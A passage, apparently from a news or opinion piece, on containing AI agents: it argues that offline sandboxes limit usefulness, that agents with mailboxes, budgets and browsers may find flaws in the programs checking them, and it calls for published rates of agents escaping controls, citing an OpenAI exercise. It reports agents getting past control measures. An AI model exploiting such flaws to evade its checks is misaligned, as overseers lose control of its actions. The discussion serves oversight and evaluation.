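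Keeping an agent on a computer without a network also rules out much of what people want agents for, such as answering customers' e-mails. Anyone who gives an agent a mailbox, a budget and a browser relies on programs to check its requests, and those programs may contain mistakes that the agent can find. The risk depends on the agent's skill and persistence, both of which are growing.

Developers could narrow the disagreement by publishing how often agents get past a full set of controls when outside testers set the tasks, including some with no solution. OpenAI's September exercise was a start, but OpenAI tested its own agents on its own systems and had to repair flaws afterwards. The useful figures would be the rate for each new model after the repairs and the time monitors took to stop the agents that got through.
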